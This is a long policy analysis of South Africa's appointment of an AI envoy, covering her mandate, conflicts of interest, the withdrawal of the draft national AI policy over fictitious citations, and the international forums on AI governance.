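The President himself described Jonas's mandate, so an American official who met Jonas could quote him on it. The only description of Jamme's role comes from a department, and it doesn't mention negotiation.

Even so, Jonas too would have needed full powers to conclude a treaty, because leading a negotiation does not include the right to sign the result. He also did not replace DIRCO's officials. AllAfrica's *President Ramaphosa Appoints Mcebisi Jonas As Special Envoy to the United States* reports that the department's director-general, Zane Dangor, had recently led a delegation of senior officials to the White House and the State Department. Jonas's appointment also filled a gap. South Africa's ambassador, Ebrahim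 Rasool, had left Washington in March 2025, and a committee chairperson at the Parliament of South Africa (2026) welcomed the appointment of his successor, Roelf Meyer, only in April 2026. It is unclear whether Jonas continued as envoy after that.

Jonas's public remarks suggest how an envoy can have influence without formal power. In Semafor's *South Africa must avoid the ‘weaponization of trade’* (2025), Jonas, then still both envoy and MTN chairman, argued that the country should move from its focus on investment treaties to a "free trade approach". The journalist thought this broke sharply with the political class's caution, so Jonas was probably doing more than repeating an agreed line. Jamme could do something similar for AI, but her audience might not know whether they were hearing South Africa's policy or her own opinion, and a vaguer mandate than his would make it harder for her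 to tell them which it was.

### Does her nationality matter?

Only South African citizens can join the Foreign Service, except for staff whom missions recruit locally. Published profiles describe Jamme as French-British or, in WISE's case, Senegalese. None of them establishes which passports she holds, and no evidence has emerged that she is a South African citizen. If she isn't, she could not become an ambassador under the current Act.

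She could still be an envoy of the kind the women's department described. Section 12A does not mention citizenship, and the Vienna Convention does not require a holder of full powers to be a national of the state granting them. In a recent precedent, President Ramaphosa made Mariana Mazzucato, an Italian-American economist, his Special Presidential Representative to one taskforce of the G20 group of large economies and asked her to contribute to another on AI and data governance, according to the Presidency's *President Ramaphosa appoints Professor Mariana Mazzucato to G20 Taskforce*. Jamme's foreign nationality is therefore a much smaller obstacle than the missing mandate. The Presidency announced Mazzucato's appointment, as it did Jonas's, which makes the lack of an announcement for Jamme more noticeable.

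### Four ministries with a claim on AI

Jamme's three subjects cut across the work of at least four departments:

- The women's department has a strong claim on digital inclusion.
- The communications department, as the drafter of AI policy, has the best claim on AI governance at home. Digital inclusion also depends on its work on internet access.
- DIRCO conducts diplomacy, including technology diplomacy.
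- The Department of Science, Technology and Innovation has an international role as well. SAnews' *Nzimande, UN Secretary-General’s Envoy on Technology meet on Global Digital Compact* (2025) covers a meeting in April 2025 between its minister, Blade Nzimande, and the UN's technology envoy. They discussed South Africa's part in carrying out the Global Digital Compact, a UN framework on digital cooperation that also covers AI.

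The department that announced Jamme's post leads on only one of her three subjects, and it shares responsibility for that one. For the other two, she needs positions from ministries that did not announce her and may not have been consulted. The Foreign Service Act allows the minister of international relations to set up coordination mechanisms, which could settle who briefs the envoy and who clears her speeches. No such arrangement for Jamme has been made public.

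A women's ministry may therefore seem an odd place for an AI envoy. It doesn't write the AI policy, run the embassies or manage the research budget, and without ties to the departments that do, an envoy could give speeches that no other department feels bound by. No named critic appears to have raised this objection publicly, but the division of responsibilities lends it some support.

The women's department has in effect explained why the post belongs there. In a statement carried by SAnews, it argued that AI must reflect the aspirations of women, young people, people with disabilities and "communities that have historically been excluded from technological progress". On this view, the post exists to address exclusion, so a ministry for excluded groups is a natural place for it. An envoy from that ministry has every reason to ask at the start whether a deaf applicant can use an automated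 job interview, whereas a technical ministry might write an entire AI strategy before anyone raised the question.

This is a good argument for an envoy on digital inclusion, but a less convincing one for an envoy on all of technology and AI, which also includes computer chips, military uses and the safety testing of advanced models. A narrower title or a public endorsement from DIRCO and the communications department would have made the arrangement easier to defend.

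### Conflicts of interest

As envoy, Jamme may meet possible donors to iamtheCODE, and a company that wanted South Africa's goodwill might give to her charity without being asked. She could also face a conflict of interest within the government, because the women's department is a partner of iamtheCODE and she might have to compare the charity's courses with other providers' when advising on workforce readiness. As a trustee of an English charity, she also has a legal duty to act in its interests, which will not always match South Africa's.

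This makes it important to know which rules bind her, and there seem to be very few. None of this is evidence that she has done anything improper.

South Africa's strict rules on outside paid work cover public service employees, and an honorary envoy is probably not one. The Department of Public Service and Administration's *Guide on Other Remunerative Work in the Public Service* (2025) is meant to help employees avoid conflicts of interest when they do such work. They need a certificate of approval, which lasts twelve months, and must attach it to their financial disclosures, according to another parliamentary reply on People's Assembly. The certificate never allows them to do business with the state.

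If Jamme were a special adviser, she could not legally do business with an organ of state. Section 8 of the Public Administration Management Act, as amended by the *Public Administration Management Amendment Act, 2025* (2026), bans employees and special advisers from doing so, with a maximum prison sentence of five years. It also bans them from being directors of a company that does such business, but only if the company is incorporated under South Africa's Companies Act, which would leave out a charity registered in England. The minister for public service may exempt some not-for-profit transactions, and an agreement under which iamtheCODE gave free courses to a department might not count as business at all.

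The Act has a bigger gap on disclosing interests. Section 8 defines "employee" widely enough to include special advisers, and that definition also applied to section 9, which covers disclosure, until the 2026 amendment removed the link. That leaves the Act's general definition, which excludes special advisers in Acts Online's *Public Administration Management Act* (2014). For the same reason, a new rule against taking jobs or payments from a supplier within a year of helping to award its contract seems to cover employees but not advisers. An adviser's contract could still require disclosure. An envoy who is neither an employee nor a special adviser appears to fall outside all of these provisions.

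General corruption law still applies to her, so she could not legally accept money for steering a contract to a company. That law does not require her to publish a list of her interests.

The government could address most of the concern with a few simple measures. Jamme could publish a declaration covering iamtheCODE, Accur8Global and their main funders, and update it when a new donor arrives. An official could attend her meetings with companies and record what they offered. She could stay out of any decision that might benefit either organisation, and iamtheCODE could refuse donations for a year from companies she had dealt with as envoy, similar to the new rule on suppliers for employees.

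Rules reproduced in Acts Online's *Public Service Commission Act, 1997* (1997) make the minister responsible for reading senior managers' declarations, though the minister may designate another person to help. An official outside the women's department would be a better choice to read Jamme's, since the department has its own partnership with her charity.

### An example: a company offers AI training

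Suppose a foreign technology company approaches Jamme at a conference. It offers to train 100,000 young South Africans in AI, free for the first year and at R400 per person a year after that. The numbers are invented, but the offer is of a kind that an envoy for technology might well receive. It would have to go through several hands:

1. Jamme listens, explains what South Africa needs and passes the offer to the government. She cannot accept it. If iamtheCODE might deliver some of the courses, she declares this and takes no further part.
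2. The government decides which department will own the programme. The women's department has a claim because the learners are young, and the communications department has one because the skills are digital. A department responsible for education would need to be involved if the course led to a recognised qualification.
3. Officials of that department negotiate. They ask what the course teaches, whether it works on a cheap phone, what the company will do with learners' data and who pays for the internet connection. Jamme may advise them.
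4. The department's director-general, who is responsible for its spending, decides whether to accept the free year as a gift. From the second year the programme would cost R40 million annually, so the department needs money in its budget. It would also normally have to invite competing bids, because the Constitution requires public buying to be fair, transparent and competitive. The free year should not give the company a head start.
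5. The director-general, or an official with written authority, signs the contract. Jamme may attend the ceremony.

This deal with a company is a contract, even if both sides call it a "national AI partnership" and sign it in Geneva. Only states and international organisations can conclude international agreements with South Africa, so the President does not have to approve the deal as a treaty, and Parliament does not vote on it as one.

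If the company's home government makes the offer instead and wants a binding agreement, DIRCO would be involved from the start. Chikunga's department could not settle the matter with its foreign counterpart, because DIRCO does not allow international agreements between ministries. According to DIRCO's *Procedure for concluding international agreements*, government lawyers check the text against domestic and international law, and DIRCO gives its political view. The responsible minister then countersigns a President's Minute, the document by which the President approves an agreement, and the President signs it. An authorised person can sign the agreement only after this.

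If the deal needed extra money from Parliament, it would also have to go to Cabinet and then to both houses. DIRCO's *Ratification/accession procedure* tells departments to allow at least eight weeks for the parliamentary stage alone.

In both versions, Jamme has the most influence before any official has seen the offer. She can decide which companies get a hearing, which proposals to recommend and how warmly to describe them. None of this requires legal authority, and much of it would leave no public record unless she or the department kept one.

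## Which South African AI policy the envoy can speak for

South Africa had no national AI policy when it named Jamme as envoy, and it still had none in early December 2026. The communications department had formally withdrawn its draft 11 days before Summer Davos opened, and the public will not see a new one before March 2027. Jamme can cite existing South African law, international agreements and the public statements of the country's leaders, but she has no settled answer to many questions about AI.

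An envoy needs a national position because the departments she speaks for may disagree, and without one she has to stay vague or improvise. Suppose another country proposes that states license the most powerful AI models before companies can release them. Communications officials may worry about the burden on South African start-ups, trade officials about investment, and the women's department about the people a faulty model would harm. A national position is what these departments agree on, including the conditions they would insist on and the points they could give up.

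### From a framework to a draft

The government had been working towards a policy for about six years. According to ITWeb, Mashologu, a senior official in the communications department, said that work began in 2020 and that South Africa led development of an AI blueprint for the African Union in 2021. The department then wrote a policy framework, dated August 2024, after studying the strategies of Chile, Rwanda and three other countries as well as the European Union's AI Act.

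Engineering News' *Deadline looms for comments on framework* describes the framework as the first step towards a national policy and gives 29 November 2024 as the deadline for comments. The department received 32 submissions. According to ISS African Futures' *South Africa's AI dilemma*, the department never published the framework in the Government Gazette, the state's official journal, and after the deadline it gave no timeline for dealing with the responses.

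Cabinet approved a full draft for public comment at its 25 March 2026 meeting, which it combined with a special sitting on 1 April. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) appeared in the Gazette on 10 April. It was 86 pages long, and the public had until 10 June to respond.

Even then, the draft was a weak basis for an envoy's statements. Cabinet had agreed only to make it public. The department's explanatory note called it "a work-in-progress" and an indication of the government's current thinking, and warned readers not to treat it as South Africa's final approach.

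### The fictitious sources

The news site News24 found that at least six of the 67 entries in the draft's reference list were fictitious. According to TechCentral, some of these cited journals that did not exist, and others credited real journals with articles they had never published. The editors of three real journals confirmed to News24 that they had not published the articles. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that on 24 April, around the time of News24's report, an organisation called Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems with the draft.

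Six out of 67 is 9%, so the figure of "at least 10%" in *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), an overview by the law firm DLA Piper, is slightly too high unless there were more fakes than News24 identified. The subject matter of the fakes is more troubling than their number, because a South African policy should rest on local research. One of the three editors works for the *South African Journal of Philosophy*. The list gives volume and page numbers for an article in that journal on South Africa's legal frameworks for AI, but a person or a program apparently made the article up.

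Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April, 16 days after its publication. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) quotes him as saying that the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility" of the draft. He thought the most plausible explanation was that AI had generated the citations and nobody had checked them properly.

The department gave Parliament's communications committee a longer explanation on 26 May. The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, said two suspended officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT while editing the draft. They had not disclosed this at the time. The suspensions were precautionary, not a finding of guilt, and the department has not named the officials.

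Jordan-Dyani also traced the references to a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish. When the committee's chairperson asked whether the fictitious references came from that document, she did not confirm it because the investigation was still open. A Chilean document would be an odd source for an invented article about South African law, so ChatGPT is the more likely source of at least that reference.

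Committee members complained that the presentation focused on remedies and skipped over what had happened, ITWeb reported. They also doubted that two people could be responsible for an error that had passed through drafting, review and approval. Malatsi accepted that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". Asked whether the government had the capability to lead policy in such a fast-moving field, he replied, "The truth of the matter is we don't."

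The formal withdrawal came after the minister's announcement. SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reports that Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, a minister in the Presidency, said at a briefing on 5 June that the withdrawal would allow the draft to be reworked. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), a two-sentence notice published in the Gazette on 12 June, withdrew the draft "in its entirety" from that day. The comment period had ended two days earlier.

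### The expert panel and the redraft

In May Malatsi appointed a seven-member panel to help with the new version. Its chair is Benjamin Rosman, an AI researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. The other members are:

- Vukosi Marivate, who directs an AI institute at the University of Pretoria and also sits on a United Nations committee on AI
- Alison Gillwald of the think tank Research ICT Africa
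- Heather Irvine, a technology lawyer at the firm Bowmans
- Tshepo Feela of the National Planning Commission
- Jabu Mtsweni, who heads a cybersecurity centre at the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research
- Lufuno Tshikalange, a lawyer

The panel advises the department, which writes the policy. *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026) lists the panel's tasks. Its members assess whether the positions in the old draft were sound, identify passages to revise or remove, and recommend real sources to replace the invented ones. They also answer the minister's questions in writing. At the end, they give an opinion on whether the new text reflects their advice. If the department publishes that opinion, it would be awkward for it to ignore the panel.

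Like Jamme, the panel's members are unpaid outsiders. But the department wrote terms of reference for them and required them to declare conflicts of interest, and nobody has documented either step in her case. She is not on the panel, and no published arrangement connects her work with its advice. If she learns in talks abroad that several African governments want common rules on AI in hiring, for example, she has no obvious way to tell the people redrafting the policy.

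The redraft is already late. In May the department planned to finish the expert review in August and the drafting in September, take the text to Cabinet in November and December, and publish it for comment in January 2027. Malatsi hoped for a finished policy by the end of the financial year on 31 March 2027. In *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, Schutters (2026) reported from a government technology conference that by September Malatsi was promising only to put a draft before Cabinet by that date.

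Reports from October confirmed the delay. Van Rooyen (2026) wrote in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that the redraft was due before Cabinet by March 2027 and that public comment would follow. Whitehead (2026) reported in *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* that an official said the text would stay private until Cabinet approved it for comment. It is unclear whether the team met its 30 November deadline.

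Whitehead (2026) reports in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* that, in late November, officials working on the AI policy redraft told Parliament's communications committee they had no mandate to brief it. Members of Parliament were meanwhile considering a dedicated AI Act. An Act could create duties that courts enforce, whereas a policy mainly guides government departments. An Act would also give Jamme something much firmer to present abroad, but Parliament would first have to write and pass it.

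Whitehead (2026) reports in *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map* that the country is missing from the Bank's map of economies with a national AI strategy, and calls this a direct consequence of the draft's collapse. That is probably only partly right. The comment period was due to run until 10 June, so even a flawless text would most likely still have been a draft when the article appeared in August. It would have put South Africa on the map only if the Bank counted drafts.

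### What the withdrawn draft proposed

The old draft no longer commits the government to anything, and it never bound companies or the public because it was a consultation document. It is still the most detailed record of what officials were considering. Cabinet's stated aim was to rework it, so parts of it may well return.

In February, Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026) reported that the government had decided against a single AI regulator. Under the draft policy, each existing regulator would have handled AI in its own field. The communications regulator, ICASA, would have overseen AI in telecoms and broadcasting, the Information Regulator would have dealt with personal data, and the Competition Commission with digital markets. The communications department would have coordinated a forum to bring them together.

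The draft then complicated this arrangement by proposing seven new institutions. One was an AI Regulatory Authority, which would monitor compliance, audit systems and issue certificates. That sounds much like the single regulator the government had decided against. The next part of the draft referred to an "AI Regulatory Council" without explaining whether it was the same body. The other six institutions were a national AI commission, an ethics board, an ombudsperson, a safety institute, a monitoring centre and an insurance "superfund" to compensate people harmed by AI when it was unclear who was liable. DLA Piper asked who would pay for the superfund and suspected that taxpayers would.

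The draft gave more attention to inclusion, the subject closest to Jamme's work. It would have required gender and human rights impact assessments to check whether an AI system, such as one that ranks job applicants, would disadvantage women or other groups. It also called for investing in assistive technology for disabled children and involving disabled people directly in discussions about AI applications that could benefit them. It would have funded start-ups run by women or young people and given the government legal exemptions to buy from them directly.

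These proposals cover all three groups that the women's department serves. But the draft lists seven bodies with key roles in regulating AI, including the communications department and the Human Rights Commission. Neither the women's department nor DIRCO, the foreign ministry, is on the list. The draft gave the communications department the task of promoting digital inclusion. So even if the draft had survived, Jamme could not have used the list to show that the ministry which announced her post had a defined role in AI policy.

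The table compares some questions a foreign official might ask with the answers available before and after the withdrawal.

| Question | Withdrawn draft | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who regulates AI? | Existing regulators in their own fields, plus a new authority | Existing regulators, under existing laws |
| Must developers test for bias against women? | Yes, through gender impact assessments | No rule specific to AI, but the Constitution forbids unfair discrimination |
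| Can people challenge an automated decision? | Yes, through an AI ombudsperson | Data protection law restricts some fully automated decisions |
| Who compensates victims when liability is unclear? | An insurance superfund | No special fund |
| What limits apply to the most capable models? | Separate thresholds, to be worked out later | No national rule |

The last row matters most for international talks. The drafters acknowledged that some highly capable models "present unpredictable risks" and wanted different regulatory thresholds for them, but left the substance to further policy work. So even on the day it came out, the draft would have given Jamme no clear instruction on, for example, licensing powerful models.

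### The positions that still stand

South African law applies to AI whether or not there is an AI policy. The Protection of Personal Information Act has a section that restricts decisions with serious effects on a person when they are based solely on an automated profile. A bank that let software reject loan applicants on that basis would have to consider this section. The Bill of Rights protects equality, dignity and privacy. Jamme can present these protections as settled law, and some countries have fewer.

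She can also cite the African Union's Continental AI Strategy of July 2024 when she speaks about African priorities, because South Africa and other African governments contributed to it. But the strategy calls on member states to adopt national policies. DLA Piper lists Egypt, Rwanda, Mauritius and Zambia as countries that have done so, and their diplomats could reasonably ask Jamme when South Africa will follow.

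Jamme can also cite the declaration from the G20 leaders' summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, held under South Africa's presidency. It supports an AI for Africa initiative, a voluntary effort to give the continent better access to computing power, skills and data. The declaration is a political commitment and does not oblige any government to pay for a data centre. But Jamme's duties include partnerships, and she can use it to ask governments and companies what they intend to contribute.

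After Jamme's appointment, South Africa called for global guardrails on AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, and President Ramaphosa addressed an AI opportunity conference in San Jose in November. Since foreign policy is ultimately his responsibility, Jamme is safest when she stays close to his wording.

Guardrails and investment are compatible up to a point. A country can seek more computing power and still want rules for how companies use it, and clear rules may even attract investors by making policy more predictable. Both aims also serve the wider goal of giving African countries a larger part in AI.

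The withdrawn draft policy combined regulation with support for industry, and these aims conflict when companies consider the cost of complying. The draft would have required audits of high-risk systems, made foreign AI providers meet local standards of accountability, and sought fair wages and psychological care for South Africans who do AI work for multinationals. It also promised tax breaks, funding for start-ups and "sandboxes", where companies test products under a regulator's supervision. In an open letter published by TechCentral, the technology investor Stafford Masie warned that the policy risked "regulating away" the country's place in the global AI economy. DLA Piper similarly thought that it treated AI more as a technology to govern than as an industry to support.

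The drafters had not settled the policy on data centres. They recommended partnerships with international cloud providers, partly to reduce the strain on local infrastructure. Directly below, they recorded "a contrary view" that relying on foreign infrastructure endangers sensitive South African data, and added that the country should plan to depend less on American and Chinese hardware. Both views are reasonable, but an envoy could have quoted the same page to a foreign cloud company and to a UN committee on data sovereignty and left them with opposite impressions.

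The redraft could settle any of these trade-offs. Until then, Jamme can honestly tell investors that South Africa welcomes AI investment and is still deciding on the conditions. She can't promise them that the conditions will be light, or assure other governments that they will be strict.

### Is it too early for an envoy?

An obvious objection to the appointment is that South Africa made it before settling its AI policy. If the envoy has to fill in the gaps herself, she may take positions that the redraft later contradicts, and the government would then have to disown her or change the policy to match what she said. She could also weaken public trust in the consultation. If she praised licensing at an international meeting this year, South Africans invited to comment on the idea in 2027 might suspect that the government had already decided.

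The references to invented articles make this harder, because responsible AI governance is one of Jamme's three subjects and anyone she speaks to about it can bring them up. She might do better to raise them first. The communications department has been developing internal rules on disclosing and checking AI use, and working with the National School of Government on guidance for other institutions. Many governments probably have officials who use chatbots without telling anyone, so an honest account of what went wrong could be one of the more useful things South Africa can offer them.

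The reply to the objection is that international talks will go ahead whether or not South Africa has a policy. The UN's Global Dialogue has already met once, and other governments will keep drafting texts. A final policy could also be a long way off. Almost 16 months passed between the close of comments on the 2024 framework and Cabinet's approval of the draft. If Cabinet approves the redraft in March 2027, the public again has 60 days to comment, and the department then works at the same pace, the final policy would be ready in about September 2028. The minister wants to move faster, but his timetable has already slipped once.

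South Africa's own history partly supports the reply. The country helped to shape the African Union's blueprint and strategy without a national AI policy, so a government can take part in international work before it has settled everything at home. But South Africa also did that work without this envoy, so the urgency of the talks is a reason to send somebody, not necessarily to create a new post.

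Jamme's subjects also differ in how much they depend on the missing national AI policy. Without it, she can still ask a company for cheaper internet access for rural schools, or argue that disabled people should help design the software they use. She can also introduce investors to South African start-ups, as long as she makes no promises about regulation. The lack of a policy limits her most in negotiating rules for advanced AI.

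On balance, the appointment was early but defensible for digital inclusion and partnerships, and premature for AI governance unless the government gives Jamme interim instructions. The communications department, DIRCO and the women's department could agree on a few pages setting out what she may present as South African law, which presidential statements she may repeat, and which subjects, such as the licensing of powerful models, she must refer back to officials. They could revise these instructions when Cabinet approves the redraft. Jamme may already have such instructions, since governments often keep them confidential, but none of the three departments has announced any.

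## Where a South African AI envoy can speak

No international body makes binding AI rules for the whole world. Governments discuss rules and funding in several forums, most of which end in non-binding statements. South Africa already sends ministers, and sometimes the President, to many of them. Jamme could help by getting subjects onto agendas and finding partners, but as of early December 2026 there was no known record of her taking part in any of these forums as envoy.

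### The main forums

| Forum | Who attends | Who speaks for a state | What it can decide | What an envoy could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue | All UN members, plus companies, researchers and civil society | Anyone the government registers to speak | Nothing binding; the co-chairs write a summary | A point in the summary, meetings with funders |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 appointed experts | Nobody | Its own findings | Evidence to use elsewhere |
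| African Union | Member states | Heads of state and ministers | Common positions and strategies | Allies for a joint proposal |
| G20 | Large economies, the EU and the African Union | Leaders, ministers and their officials | Political commitments | Support for African projects |
| AI summits | Those the host invites | Usually leaders or ministers | Voluntary declarations | Partnerships, private talks with other officials |
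| World Economic Forum | Those the Forum invites | Usually ministers | Nothing on governments' behalf | Introductions to companies |

Jamme's title does not give her the right to speak in any of these places. South Africa would have to put her on its delegation for the forums that governments run. The World Economic Forum could invite her directly, as one of its Young Global Leaders, but she would need to say whether she was representing South Africa or iamtheCODE.

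At the African Union, an envoy would do most of her work before meetings. Heads of state and ministers adopt the common positions, but officials draft them, and an envoy can look for support while the text can still change. Geness (2026), in *UN Dialogue on AI will write rules, Africa cannot be a spectator*, describes technology diplomacy as 54 African nations "aligning where they can" instead of negotiating separately. He works in Johannesburg for the software company SAP, and the UN invited him to Geneva in July.

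The G20 is less promising at the moment. When South Africa held the presidency in 2025, its communications minister, Malatsi, spoke for it on technology. He welcomed delegates to the Digital Economy Working Group and a separate task force on AI (*Second meeting of the Digital Economy Working Group*), and later addressed the closing meeting in Cape Town (*Opening address G20 Digital Economy Working Group*). The think tank Research ICT Africa was already asking how developing countries could sustain their partnerships after the handover to the United States (*RIA hosts United Nations Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies*, 2025). In November 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit. Jamme's chances at the G20 are probably better in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency.

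The AI summits are a series of international meetings, each with a different host. At the one in India in February 2026, South African policymakers joined a closed-door discussion with counterparts from Rwanda, Ghana, Kenya, Uganda, Indonesia and India. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), the discussion covered AI infrastructure, governance, regulation and safety. A small meeting like this may suit an envoy better than a speech to a large audience, because officials can ask each other what worked.

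The World Economic Forum is an obvious place for Jamme to speak. allAfrica's *SA to Host Special WEF Summit in 2027* (2026) reports that finance minister Enoch Godongwana led South Africa's delegation to Davos in January 2026, accompanied by five ministers covering foreign affairs, trade, small business, energy and tourism. Neither Malatsi nor Chikunga went, so none of the six ministers had technology as a main responsibility.

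### What happened in Geneva

The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue in August 2025 to fulfil a promise governments made in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. The Dialogue has no mandate to make binding rules, as Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) explains.

The first session, on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries, more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, the EU's diplomatic service gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. On either count, some of the UN's 193 members did not attend, although Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describe all 193 as sitting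 at the same table.

Six months of consultations came first, with more than 1,500 written submissions. According to the ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building highest, while most other groups ranked safety highest. Capacity-building means giving countries the skills, institutions and equipment to develop and regulate AI themselves. Jamme's subjects cover both priorities, since digital inclusion needs capacity and responsible AI governance is largely about safety and rights.

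The two days had four themes: the opportunities AI brings and its wider effects, the gap between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and human oversight. At the start of the first thematic session, the United Nations explained that states and other participants could speak in each session if they had signed up beforehand. Governments could also apply, by an extended deadline of 28 May, to have a head of state or government, a minister or another "high-level representative" help chair a session. Jamme might have qualified as a high-level representative, but applications closed almost four weeks before Summer Davos began.

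At the opening, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global system of AI governance, proposed a pledge on child safety, and asked for guaranteed access to AI for developing countries. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who talked mainly about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative wanted an independent scientific basis for decisions and warned against a race to the bottom.

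The main product was a summary by the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which they saw agreement emerging:

- AI holds promise for development, but countries need the capacity to use and shape it as well as access to it.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine who benefits, so sustained investment and cooperation are essential.
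- Developers and governments must consider human rights throughout an AI system's life, and in particular protect children.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The co-chairs' summary described what they had heard, and a government can ignore any sentence it disagrees with. The wording matters to an envoy mainly because governments can quote the sentences they like in the next negotiation.

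### What African states and women's groups asked for

Uruguay made the broadest set of requests, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries that includes South Africa and most of the rest of Africa. The Group of 77 (2026) asked the UN to make AI capacity-building permanent, put voluntary financing schemes into operation, use the Dialogue to arrange practical cooperation, and coordinate its own agencies better. It proposed judging success by how many more developing countries gained access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships.

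Individual African governments made similar points. Simeon (2026) reported from Geneva, in *Namibia calls for greater investment and global cooperation to bridge AI divide*, that Namibia's technology minister, Emma Theofelus, asked for investment in digital infrastructure, skills and fair access to AI.

The co-chairs agreed with them that access without capacity is not enough and that investment is essential, which is close to the Group of 77's own language. But the co-chairs' four points include no fund, sum of money or deadline. Guterres has separately called for a global fund for AI capacity in developing countries, according to the United Nations' *News and Resources*. Three days before the Dialogue opened, his technology office also announced a collaboration with the African Telecommunications Union on AI skills and digital public infrastructure. A South African envoy who wants practical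 results might do better to ask what that collaboration offers her country than to request more text on the digital divide.

Gender-equality groups fared worse. Three networks, among them the World Association for Christian Communication, sent the Dialogue and the neighbouring AI for Good summit seven requests, set out in WACC's *Women’s Human Rights, Gender Equality and AI*. They asked for:

- research to inform policy
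- regulation shared between the state and industry
- transparency about algorithms, with outside audits
- AI literacy for women and girls
- encouragement for women's organisations to use AI tools
- safe conditions for women and girls online
- action against gender-based violence and the impunity that surrounds it

One of their reasons was that facial recognition is less accurate for women, so the police are more likely to misidentify them. Another was that systems trained on old hiring data can repeat old discrimination. They also cited the use of AI to make fake sexual images and harass women in politics and journalism.

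The co-chairs' four points name children but not women, girls or disabled people. Human rights cover all of these groups, and speakers may have raised them in the sessions. Still, an envoy from South Africa's women's department could aim to have the co-chairs name the people her department serves at the next session. This is a modest goal, and success would be easy to check. It would not make any employer test its hiring software, but campaigners could cite it when asking their own governments for a law that does.

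### Marivate's seat on the scientific panel

Vukosi Marivate, the Pretoria computer scientist who advises Malatsi on the redrafted AI policy, already sits on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but he does not speak for South Africa there. The UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants in 140 countries, and their terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to iAfrica (2026).

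Members serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence on what AI can do and how it is affecting people. Marivate would have to report a finding even if it embarrassed his own government. An envoy, by contrast, presents her government's position whether or not she agrees with it, and she should not announce a different one even if a study persuades her.

If the panel finds that automated job interviews misjudge people who speak isiZulu or Sesotho, Marivate can help establish how large the error is and how sure the panel should be. He cannot offer South Africa's support for an international testing rule, because he has no authority from the government. Jamme could offer that support if the government instructed her to. She could cite the panel's finding as her reason, but she should not ask Marivate to soften or strengthen it.

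The panel keeps this separation quite strictly. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July, and the co-chairs, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The panel recognised that by the time the evidence on a danger is clear, it may be too late for governments to act. Governments and their envoys therefore have to decide what to do in the meantime.

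An envoy could usefully raise Marivate's own concerns. He has asked how many of South Africa's 12 official languages have been properly digitised, since language models learn from digital text. He has also criticised the conditions of African workers who help build AI systems in places with weak labour protection. Jamme could turn either concern into a request, for instance by asking a technology company to pay for recordings in a neglected language.

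### Does a handful of countries shape AI's future?

SAnews reported that the women's department objected to "a handful of countries or institutions" shaping AI's future. Developing countries often make this objection. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), for a session that opened two days after the department's statement, objected to decisions by "a handful of large economies alone". The department was saying how things should be, but its argument assumes that a few countries dominate now.

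Computing power is concentrated in fewer countries than "a handful" suggests. The UN panel reported that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Everyone else, including Europe, Japan and the Gulf states, shares the remaining 10% or so. These figures cover only the largest machines, but those matter most for training advanced models.

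CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* reports a statement by two civil society coalitions that a few American and Chinese corporations control over 90% of AI data centre capacity. This figure is similar to the previous one, but it measures who owns the equipment, wherever it is located. If an American company built a large AI data centre outside Johannesburg, South Africa would gain some capacity within its borders, but the corporations' share would rise.

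Africa has about a fifth of the world's people but less than 1% of its data centre capacity, according to figures that Geness cites. Basic access is also a problem, since only 38% of Africans used the internet in 2024, compared with 68% of people worldwide.

Participation in talks about AI is much more even. The UN's *Featured Attendees (2026)* page for the Dialogue lists leaders or ministers from 16 African countries. Several African presidents or prime ministers also sit alongside technology executives such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang on a commission that the ITU launched in July.

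China and the United States have set up rival AI groups. China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has 29 founding members. Roughly ten are African, including South Africa, according to TechCentral. That is about a third, slightly more than Africa's share of UN membership. The remark that WAICO had "few African participants", from a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, therefore seems too harsh. The American group, Pax Silica, aims to secure supplies of chips, energy and minerals for AI. It has 24 signatories, none of them African.

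The department's claim is right about hardware but only partly right about governance. African governments are well represented at meetings that produce non-binding summaries, but they are absent from Pax Silica, a pact that could influence who gets chips and investment. Pax Silica is also non-binding, but the US State Department has said it intends to put $250 million into a fund for extracting critical minerals, and countries outside the pact may find it harder to attract such funding.

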